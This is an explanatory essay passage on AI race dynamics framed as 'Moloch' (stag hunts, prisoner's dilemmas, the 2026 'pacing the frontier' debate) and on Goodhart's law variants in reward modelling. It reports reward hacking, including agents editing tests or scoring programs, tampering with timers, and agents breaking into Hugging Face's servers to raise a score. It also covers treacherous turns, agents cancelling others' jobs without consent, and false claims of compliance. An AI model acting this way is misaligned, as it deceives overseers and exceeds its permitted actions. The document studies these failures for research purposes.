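Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but each may be tempted away by a passing hare. Each lab does best to match what it expects from its rival, choosing care if it expects care (50 against 45) and speed if it expects speed (12.5 against 5). Mutual care and mutual speed are therefore both stable, and the labs' expectations of each other determine which one they reach. With these numbers, a lab should choose care if it is more than 60% confident that its rival will. Inspectors who can show each lab what the other is doing are enough to keep both careful, without penalties.

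In this model, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the risk from a single fast lab passes about 44%. Above 80%, a lab does best by being careful, whatever its rival does. Both thresholds are lower for leaders who think a catastrophe is worse than losing the race, as people who expect to die in one presumably do. If they count a catastrophe as a loss of 100, the first threshold falls to about 21%. Two executives in the same race can therefore believe they are playing different games if their estimates of P(doom) differ.

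Alexander's fish farmers are in a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players. His country of electric shocks is closer to a stag hunt, because its citizens would have no reason to keep obeying the rules if they all came to expect that nobody would enforce them. "Moloch" covers both, so readers can't tell from the word alone whether a problem calls for better information or for enforcement.

Rivals who meet repeatedly can sometimes cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each can punish the other's cheating next time. That threat is weak in AI if labs expect the first to finish to win for good, as believers in FOOM do.

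### Racing to the Precipice

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute had modelled an AI race before Alexander wrote his essay. In "Racing to the Precipice" (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined teams of differing skill that can each give up safety to go faster. The team with the best combination of skill and speed wins, and its level of safety is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. They found that disaster can become more likely when there are more teams, or when there is more enmity, meaning that teams mind a rival's victory more.

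Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is 0.3 ahead on a scale where giving up all safety is worth 1. If each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the other team could overtake it by giving up safety, and would have nothing to lose by trying.

If each team values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the leader can raise its safety to 0.6. To overtake, the other team would have to cut its safety below 0.3, which would give it less than a 30% chance of winning safely. Staying behind gives it a 60% chance of seeing its rival win safely, which it values as much as a 30% chance of doing so itself. The lower enmity cuts the risk from 70% to 40% with no change in the teams' skill.

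Their most surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. Information helped in the stag hunt above, but it was information about how careful a rival was being. An inspector may therefore calm a race by reporting that a rival is following its safety rules, but speed it up by reporting that the rival's next model is much stronger.

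### Who took up the image

Armstrong was among the first to take up Alexander's image. In his post *Moloch*, he called the essay one of the most "beautiful, disturbing, poetical" accounts of the future and wrote that FHI might do some research on the idea.

In February 2019 a group of developers on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, led by Ameen Soleimani, launched MolochDAO, a fund named after the problem it was meant to solve. Companies that build on Ethereum all benefit from its shared infrastructure, but each would rather let the others pay for it. MolochDAO's members pool their money and vote on grants for that infrastructure. Members who dislike a decision can leave and take their remaining share, so the fund works without anyone in overall control.

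By 2023 "Moloch" had entered the debate about AI. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had published an open letter calling for a pause, discussed the letter on Lex Fridman's podcast. Arkimedz's *Understanding Moloch* (2023), a blog post from that May, notes that "Moloch" came up repeatedly in the conversation and calls the idea "difficult to understand at first". The blogger looked it up on Wikipedia, found mostly the biblical demon, and had to go back to Alexander's essay.

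Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player, has done much to explain the idea of Moloch to general audiences, including in a 2023 TED talk about competition in AI. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, she called Moloch "the God of unhealthy competition" and gave the example of countries that spend heavily on their armies even though all of them would prefer an agreement not to. When the host asked whether Moloch could exist without competitors, she preferred to define it in terms of competition.

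All of these people except Armstrong, who was addressing readers of the essay, used Alexander's Moloch but left out his Gardener. Tegmark wanted a pause, MolochDAO's founders wanted voluntary funding, and the remedy in Boeree's example is a treaty. The sample is small, but the reason is probably that someone who uses Moloch to warn people about the race to superintelligence can't easily add that the cure is to let a superintelligence rule the universe.

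### Moloch's Bargain

In October 2025, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) brought the name Moloch into machine learning research. El and Zou trained two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of twenty people, who each compared two versions of every message and picked one.

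El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns from the version of a message that most of the audience preferred. In text feedback, it also learns to predict what the audience thought of both versions. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for harmful content, such as pitches that misrepresented the product.

The trained models usually beat the untrained ones, with win rates up to 7.5 percentage points above an even split. El and Zou tested one case on real people, who also preferred the trained model, choosing the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Harmful content also rose for nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by 14.7% with rejection fine-tuning and by 28.9% with text feedback.

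The paper's abstract pairs each gain with a harm, as if one led to the other, but two of the three pairs combine results from different training runs. The table shows the harm from the same run as each quoted gain.

| Setting | Gain in the abstract | Harm in the abstract | Harm in the run that produced the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3 points (Llama, rejection fine-tuning) | 14.0% more deceptive marketing (Llama, text feedback) | 5.7% more |
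| Elections | 4.9 points (Llama, text feedback) | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism (Qwen, rejection fine-tuning) | 26.2% and 8.5% more |
| Social media | 7.5 points (Qwen, text feedback) | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour (same run) | Same |

The corrected figures still show harm rising alongside success, but the increases in harm are relative, and most start from a low base. Qwen's disinformation on social media, for example, rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. In one run, rejection fine-tuning made Qwen's sales pitches misrepresent products 57.1% more often, yet they beat the untrained model's by only 0.08 points.

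The experiment also tests only half of Alexander's principle. The trained models gained an advantage because they competed against untrained ones. In a multipolar trap, rivals would then copy the training, which would remove the advantage but leave the extra falsehoods. Part of the effect doesn't need rivals, because any system trained to win approval may learn to please people instead of informing them. El and Zou call for stronger governance and better incentives, so they too use the image of Moloch without adopting Alexander's remedy.

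### When AI agents share a resource

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied a situation more like the fish farms, in which AI agents work for different people who share something scarce. In one of their settings, between 4 and 16 researchers each have jobs to run overnight on a shared budget that can't cover them all. When one agent running on Claude Opus 5 worked for all of them, it achieved 64% of the best possible result. When each researcher had a separate agent, the agents achieved 30% if they could message one another and 7% if they couldn't.

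Most of the teams failed because no one set priorities, and greed explains little of the failure. As the teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models did grab resources, cancelling or shrinking others' jobs without consent about four to seven times a night. But runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs without it, because at least someone was deciding which jobs mattered. These failures differ from Alexander's traps, in which everyone works hard at the wrong thing.

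Modest remedies helped. With an extra agent that had no jobs of its own and was told to rank jobs by value and direct the others, teams serving four or eight researchers outperformed the single agent, but the largest teams did not. In another setting, four agents competed to get software fixes into a release before a deadline. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader as with one, as long as all of them knew which fixes mattered most. Shared information was enough for them to coordinate, as it is in a stag hunt.

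### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In June 2026, Anthropic floated a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that it would require the leading labs to take part and to have a credible way to show they had slowed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes 2026) quotes the company's argument that a pause by one lab alone "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. The argument fits the idea of a trap, since a lab that is careful alone does worst in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt.

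On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which, according to Fortune (2026), asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if necessary. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face's servers while trying to score higher on a test. The incident had shaken Altman, who said that the industry might have to pace itself. Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma in its headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), but the signatories were mainly asking for the means to verify and coordinate a slowdown, which a stag hunt also requires.

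On 12 September, Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly, though not stop. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development since the summer and that the Hugging Face attack showed how a swarm of agents could act together against its makers' wishes. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, but he now thought that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

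Amodei blamed commercial incentives for "a race to the bottom", an ordinary phrase for what Alexander called Moloch. His plan had three steps:

- Each lab gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
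- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

A stag hunt calls for the evaluators because they let each lab see what the others are doing. Anthropic committed to using them immediately, without waiting for other labs, but it did not promise to slow down alone.

Altman agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), a software developer's blog, quotes Altman's reply and remarks that the two men "don't agree on very much". *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported Musk's support the same day. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) gives Musk's whole reply as "Dario is right". Altman's promise fits a stag hunt, in which one player's assurance makes it easier for the next to give one. But a lab can admit evaluators without delaying the training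 of its next model, and Musk's reply did not commit him to anything.

President Trump rejected the idea as a gift to China, and on 14 September he called its premise a "sick conspiracy". Three days later, Grech noted that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the idea since. If the support of Amodei's two rivals fades as soon as it hurts their interests, assurances alone won't be enough.

Dave Karpf, who often analyzes manifestos by technology executives, thought that the evaluators would fail without government enforcement. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that banks accept supervisors only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He argued that an evaluator who works at Anthropic's offices for a fraction of what its employees earn will eventually apply for a job there. He expected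 the relationship to be more like that between the energy company Enron and its accountants, Arthur Andersen, who failed to stop its fraud.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), moved in Karpf's direction. It proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps to the whole industry. In terms of the two tables, Amodei had moved from a remedy for the stag hunt to one for the prisoner's dilemma.

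He also described a way to change the payoffs without a law, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the first table, care would become the better choice if the extra talent and customers it brought a lab were worth more than 24.

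Zvi Mowshowitz argues, and Amodei partly admits, that the strategy works best for the company in the lead and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low.

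### Is AI development really a trap?

Some critics think that Alexander made competition sound more destructive than it is. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, written years before the pacing debate, that real competition is rarely strict enough to destroy everything else people value. In most markets, a firm can do a small kindness without going bankrupt. This is a good answer to the claim that competition always destroys those values in the end, but it is less reassuring about a race where a lead of a few months might decide the outcome.

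The economics blog Nintil objects to Alexander's apparent assumption that people are completely selfish, and suggests that making them only 95% selfish would improve the outlook. If each fish farmer valued another person's dollar at five cents, switching off the filter would save the farmer $299 after the loss from extra waste, and cost the others $999, which the farmer would count as about $50. The farmer would still switch it off. But if the waste also cost 10,000 villagers a dollar each, the farmer would count the total harm as about $550 and leave the filter on. A little kindness therefore makes the most difference where the harm falls on a great many people, as it would in an AI catastrophe. It would not change the decision of a farmer who doesn't believe that the waste is harmful.

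Others doubt that AI companies are sacrificing safety to competition. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that moving resources into alignment work would be "selfishly good for the individual labs", all of which invest far too little in it. If he is right, part of the problem is a mistake that a lab could correct alone, without a treaty. The reply is that this applies only to the first, easiest improvements in safety, and a lab that had made them all would still have to choose between care and speed.

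In "AI Is Not an Arms Race", a 2023 essay for *Time*, Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully, but some consider sprinting because they think they can do it more safely than the person next to them. In an arms race, a country is usually safer with weapons than without them, whatever its enemy does, but sprinting on thin ice may drown the sprinter too. This corresponds to the second table, or to the case where the risk is above 80% and care is always best. But developers disagree about how thin the ice is. Someone who accepts Yann LeCun's estimate that the risk is below 0.01% has little reason to walk, and one sprinter can endanger everybody.

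A trap for competitors can be good for everyone else. Shops that undercut one another would all earn more if they agreed to keep prices high, but customers benefit when they can't. Whether a race is a trap in Alexander's sense therefore depends partly on how it affects people outside it. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* connects El and Zou's paper to earlier work on AI agents that collude to fix prices and divide up markets, where the harm comes from too much cooperation. Preventing such collusion is one reason the law makes it hard for AI companies to agree to slow down.

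### The wish for control

Carlsmith accepts much of Alexander's account of competition but is wary of his remedy. He points out that Alexander saw the danger himself. Alexander wrote that central coordination risks producing a Stalin, while complete freedom leaves everyone stuck in multipolar traps. He called the choice between them a really hard problem, but by the end of the essay he had chosen the Gardener.

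Carlsmith thinks the choice depends on several unsettled questions, including how much of a disadvantage goodness is in a competition and how well minds much smarter than ours would coordinate without a ruler. He also finds it awkward that the Gardener resembles the AI that people who worry about AI describe, which wants to rule the universe and use everything in it for its own ends. The Gardener would also rule the universe. It differs only in its values, and everyone trusts their own values. Pluralism, individual rights, and checks and balances grew partly out of experience with rulers who were sure that they meant well.

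Defenders of the Gardener can answer that if people refuse to choose a ruler, competition might eventually produce one that shares nobody's values. This is a reason to prefer a Gardener to that ruler, but not to the treaties, inspections and penalties that most people who talk about Moloch have in mind, which don't require anyone to rule the universe.

### Does the image excuse anyone?

Blaming the race on Moloch may suggest that the people running the companies aren't responsible for it. Karpf argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. He believes that Amodei's concern is genuine, but says Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Amodei also rejects fatalism. In his November essay, he criticised people who imagine AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argued that the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern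 it.

In Alexander's own account, the participants have less of an excuse than the image of Moloch suggests. The farmer who switches off a filter has made a decision, and so has the one who stays out of the pact. AI companies also help set the payoffs in their race by deciding when to sell shares, what to promise investors and which laws to lobby for.

If competition really traps AI developers, that excuses a company for refusing to slow down alone, but not for opposing a rule that would bind everyone, because someone caught in a prisoner's dilemma should want such a rule. An executive who blames competition and then fights enforceable limits must either distrust whoever would enforce them or prefer the race. Amodei has asked for limits that would bind his competitors as well as Anthropic. Karpf replies that Amodei asks only for rules that favour Anthropic, so it matters which parts of a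 law each company tries to remove.

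## Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law is the idea that a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people actually want, tends to stop tracking that goal once someone pushes hard to raise it. AI developers who race each other compete largely on proxies, such as benchmark scores and user ratings of answers. A British economist stated the law as a joke in 1975, and an anthropologist gave it its popular wording in 1997. Rationalists borrowed the term and divided it into four variants, which have different causes and call for different remedies.

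### From monetary targets to a slogan

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. There are several ways to measure the money supply, and each bank tended to pick the one that had predicted national income most reliably. By 1975 many of these measures no longer predicted income reliably, especially those that banks had chosen as targets. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that year that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

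In an account that a central banking blog posted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart later wrote that he meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and had only limited evidence for it. He thought it often holds because people change their behaviour to meet a target, and because the authorities that set the target may overlook manipulation to claim success. In an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he said the line had made him better known than perhaps hundreds of academic articles had.

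Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities, contains the version most people quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, who had written about the history of accountability a year earlier. Her example was the upper-second degree, which shows less about any particular student the more people expect every student to get one. Her version is broader than Goodhart's because it covers any measure and allows no exceptions, while he described a tendency in statistical relationships that policymakers use for control.

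### Garrabrant's taxonomy

On 30 December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, posted *Goodhart Taxonomy* on LessWrong. He argued that the law covers at least four different mechanisms, and his examples of each include one about height and basketball. David Manheim then helped him turn the post into a paper (MIRI, *New paper*, 2018), *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which added formal definitions and several subtypes.

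| Variant | Why the proxy fails | Garrabrant's example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A high score is partly luck | The best player is only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer would probably not be as good |
| Extremal | The old pattern breaks down in extreme cases | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | Raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal | Someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball |
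| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal exploits the proxy | Aspiring professionals lie about their height |

### Regressional: when a high score is partly luck

Suppose a company uses a reward model to choose between a chatbot's answers. A reward model learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers and predicts which ones people would prefer. Its score for each answer is the answer's true value plus random noise. Both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise is independent of the value. An answer scores 4. The formula for its expected value is:

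expected value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of noise)

This gives 4 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 2. A score of 4 could come from a value of 4 with no noise, or from a value of 2 with 2 points of noise. Extreme values and extreme noise are both rare, so under these assumptions the second is about 55 times as likely as the first. The expected value is what a Bayesian with a prior centred on 0 would estimate after seeing the score, so *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, calls this variant the easiest to beat and recommends "just use Bayes!"

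The answer with the highest score is still the best choice, because an answer scoring 3 has an expected value of only 1.5. But the company would be wrong to expect a value of 4. It can also collect more data. If *n* independent readings of the same answer average 4, the noise in the average has a variance of 1/*n*, and the expected value is 4*n*/(*n* + 1). That is 3 after three readings and 3.6 after nine. Garrabrant's other remedy is to choose with one proxy, then estimate the value with a second one whose errors are independent, as researchers do when they set aside some of their data for testing.

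### Extremal: when the pattern breaks down

A proxy may track the goal well in ordinary cases and badly in extreme ones, and strong optimisation leads to extreme cases. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length. OpenAI had already seen models produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

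Suppose an answer's real quality is 10*L* − *L*², where *L* is its length in hundreds of words, and people have rated only answers of 100 and 200 words. Their qualities are 9 and 16, so a reward model that fits a straight line adds 7 points for every extra hundred words. It gives a 1,000-word answer a score of 72, but the answer's real quality is 0. The best answer is 500 words long, with a quality of 25. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure model insufficiency. They distinguish it from a change of regime, which happens, for example, when wind becomes too strong for the instrument that measures it.

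More ratings of 100-word and 200-word answers wouldn't help here, but ratings of longer answers would. Where such ratings don't exist, Garrabrant suggests settling for a high score instead of the highest one. One method is quantilization, which picks at random from, say, the top 1% of ordinary options. Another is regularisation, which penalises a system for straying far from familiar behaviour.

### Causal: when raising the proxy does nothing

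Two things can be correlated without either causing the other. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so length predicts quality, but a model that pads its answers adds words without adding information. Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that he couldn't think of a good AI example of the causal variant. Gao and colleagues gave the padding example five years later.

Garrabrant distinguishes the causal variant from the others by noting that it disappears if people only select and never intervene. An editor who picks the longer of two answers, both written without any thought of length, will usually get the more informative one. If the editor instead tells the writers to write more, length stops being a sign of informativeness. People should therefore check that a proxy causally contributes to the goal before intervening on it. Manheim and Garrabrant call the most direct failure of this kind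 metric manipulation. Their example is a teacher who changes the grades, which does not improve the students' learning and makes the grades useless for measuring it.

### Adversarial: when someone exploits the proxy

In colonial Hanoi the French authorities paid a bounty for rat tails. According to *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018), rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish such "cobra effects", named after a similar story from India, from cases where the other party already had its own goal. In a cobra effect, the person who sets the target creates the motive for gaming it.

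Garrabrant's AI example is of the other kind. An AI whose goals differ from its makers' may behave well in training until it has the power to take over. Its makers use good behaviour in training as a proxy for lasting good behaviour, and the AI has a reason to satisfy the proxy without sharing their goal. Rationalists call the moment when such an AI stops cooperating a "treacherous turn".

More data of the same sort can make this problem worse. Suppose the answer that scores 4 has a true value of 1, and the chatbot has learned a trick that adds 3 to every reading. The average stays at about 4 however many readings the company takes. The formula for noise gives an estimate of 2 after one reading, 3.6 after nine and 3.96 after 99, so the company becomes more confident in a figure almost four times the true value. Labelled examples of the trick would help until the chatbot found another one.

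Garrabrant suggested only two remedies. Keeping the proxy secret may work against people, but he thought it unlikely to work against a superintelligence. The other was to choose a very simple proxy and optimise it so hard that an adversary has no room to add anything, though he stressed that this was not a good plan.

Goodhart himself has worked on a more tractable version of the problem. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, consider a model that makes predictions from data that people can alter at a known cost. A lender, for example, might judge applicants by figures that they can improve with some effort. The lender can work out how applicants would alter their figures under each candidate formula, then test the formula on the altered figures. This makes the prediction manipulation-proof, but only if the lender knows what manipulation costs. The method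 is hard to apply to a very capable AI, because nobody can list everything it might try, let alone work out the cost of each option.

### How well the four categories fit

The taxonomy is more useful for choosing remedies than for understanding what Goodhart meant. Garrabrant believes the adversarial variant is the main mechanism behind the original law, a view that fits Goodhart's remarks about people adjusting their behaviour to a target. The regressional variant has little to do with monetary policy, and statisticians have long known it as regression to the mean. Manheim and Garrabrant admit that their categories "do not match what was originally discussed".

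LessWrong readers have also complained that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful, and that it refers to agents while the regressional and extremal categories are purely statistical. Some have proposed replacements, including the one in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*. The objections are fair, since a single failure can belong to several categories. But the categories are still more useful than the single word "Goodhart" to a company that sees its proxy failing and has to decide whether to collect more readings, test unfamiliar cases or look for cheating.

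### Measuring over-optimisation

The best-known experiment on Goodhart's law in AI dates from 2022 and used models of the GPT-3 generation. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tested how far a company can optimise against a reward model before the results get worse. Human judges would have been very expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons.

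They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself so that it earns higher proxy scores. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two simple curves fitted the gold score *R*:

Best-of-*n*: R = d(α − βd)

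Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here *d* measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from where it started. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. It returns to zero when *d* is 5, which would require picking the best of about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point.

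Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve after seeing results for *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they already had. They also found that β shrank smoothly as the reward model grew, and that more training data led to higher gold scores and "less goodharting", although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

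"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" uses Garrabrant's variants to interpret its curves. If noise were the only problem, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score, but it eventually falls. The paper attributes most of the fall, and of the β term in its fitted formulas, to the extremal variant, because optimisation had pushed the answers outside the range on which the reward model was trained. It considers its models too weak for adversarial strategies, and warns that the curves might stop holding once models become capable of them.

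Later work supports the general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits training methods that have no separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much extra data helps, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

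The slow growth is more certain than its exact form, because a plain logarithm fitted their smallest reward models almost equally well. Their result also holds only while the model stays within a limited distance of its starting point, and that limit should grow with the logarithm of the data. Their experiments selected from answers that a model had already written, so they don't cover an agent that can interfere with its own scoring.

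### Catastrophic Goodhart

Companies often add a penalty on KL divergence so that training doesn't take a model too far from its original behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty may fail, depending on how the reward model's errors are distributed. Errors are light-tailed if huge ones almost never occur, as with people's heights, and heavy-tailed if huge ones are rare but still occur, as with people's wealth.

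Suppose a model behaves as it did before training, except that one time in a hundred it gives a worthless answer that the reward model wrongly scores at 1,000. This raises its average reward by 10. Giving a worthless answer scored at a million once in 100,000 times also adds 10, but changes the model's behaviour much less. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some answers have even more inflated scores, so a model can get an enormous average reward while staying almost identical to the original and being no more useful. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

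If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the answers' true value, the true value instead keeps rising without limit as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores looked light-tailed, which suggests that the failure heavy-tailed errors can cause was not an immediate danger for models like these. But they doubted that errors are independent of true value in practice, and noted that later sources of reward might have heavier tails.

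Limiting how much reward one answer can receive prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but it doesn't prevent cheating. For example, a coding agent that receives a reward of 1 if its program passes the tests and 0 if it fails can still cheat by changing the tests.

### Reward hacking

Researchers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways the designers did not intend. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, defines it as chasing the score "without doing the intended engineering work". Examples include editing the scoring program or recovering hidden answers.

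METR reported in June 2025 that recent frontier models were doing such things. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, METR's cases included models that exploited visible tests, used stored answers and tampered with the timer in speed tasks. In 2026, OpenAI agents went much further and broke into Hugging Face's servers to score higher on a test. Gao and colleagues had left such adversarial behaviour out of their curves.

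Most of these cases are closer to a cobra effect than to a treacherous turn. A coding agent can change a test file without a secret plan, because its training rewarded passing tests. Comparing a model with and without such training can show whether the training is responsible. *EvalSafetyGap* describes one such comparison, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The increase is large, but it comes from one benchmark and one family of models.

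Telling agents to produce valid results does little to prevent reward hacking. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven frontier agents on machine learning tasks that contained deliberate shortcuts, and classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted work that they had recognised as invalid. The paper presents its figure as a lower bound on how often agents take such shortcuts when they are available, but this is doubtful because the tasks are artificial and a planted shortcut may be unusually easy to find. The figure also doesn't measure how often hacking happens in ordinary work, where many tasks offer no shortcut.

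Rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers count different things. *OWE-Bench* counts an attempt only if an agent carries it out and its commands show the purpose, but includes attempts that the agent later reversed. It records false claims of success separately. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants traps in 89 coding environments so that software detects each hack automatically. *EvalSafetyGap* advises against combining such figures into one rate, and recommends that researchers report what they counted and whether the behaviour continues once someone closes the loophole.

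People game benchmarks too. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists training on data that includes the test questions, reporting only the best results and tuning a model to please its raters. The taxonomy is useful here because these practices need different corrections. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model on a benchmark where luck moves each score by about a point (one standard deviation). The best score will on average be about 1.5 points too high. This is the regressional variant, and testing the winner on new questions removes the error. New questions also solve the problem if the test questions leaked into the training data, whereas running the same test again would only repeat the inflated score. A model that flatters its raters may do well on new questions too, so the raters have to change how they judge.

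*Why machines will still not rule the world* also argues that a fixed benchmark can't show how a model will perform when conditions change. This is a good argument against relying on old benchmarks, but a weaker one against tests that researchers keep renewing.

### Which part spread

The slogan has spread furthest, and people usually quote it in Strathern's words. Gao and colleagues open with it, and *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's open science glossary, applies it to the ways universities evaluate research. Rohde's guide to Silicon Valley's memes includes it too. *Escaping the Mode Lottery* (2026) tests language models with four prompts about Goodhart's law, and a sample answer gives Strathern's sentence as the law without naming her.

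None of this is good evidence of rationalist influence, because the slogan was widespread in Britain long before LessWrong existed. "Reward hacking" has a separate history. AI researchers, including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, used it in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016, before Garrabrant's post. It is the usual term in system cards, the reports that labs publish about new models. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude 4 has a section with that title, as do METR's 2025 report and several other works cited in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) in their own titles.

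The verb "goodharting" is better evidence. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* used it in 2018 and credited Manheim and Garrabrant. By 2022 it had appeared in an OpenAI technical paper that also cites them.

The taxonomy also reached AI research, but few researchers have applied it. Gao and colleagues applied all four variants to their results. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the four, then argues more broadly against relying too heavily on metrics. Later papers tend to cite Manheim and Garrabrant for the general idea. Aouad and colleagues cite them when introducing over-optimisation, and *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) cites them for the slogan, which they did not write. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) mentions that Manheim and Garrabrant categorised variants, then discusses its own version, "Extinction-level"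 Goodhart's law. These papers are too few to prove a trend, but they show that researchers can cite the taxonomy without using its distinctions.

Even the names of the variants have changed in meaning. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) studies AI systems that promise to follow a procedure and then don't, such as by saying they will read files one at a time and then reading them in a batch. Reviewers who see only the text can't tell whether the system complied. The paper calls this "regressional Goodhart" and defines the term as a correlation that breaks at the optimum. In Garrabrant's regressional variant, the noise is random and a higher score still means a higher expected value. A reader who understood the label in Garrabrant's sense would collect more ratings of the text, but those can't reveal what the system did. Logs of its actions can, and the paper relies on them.

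### Do all metrics fail?

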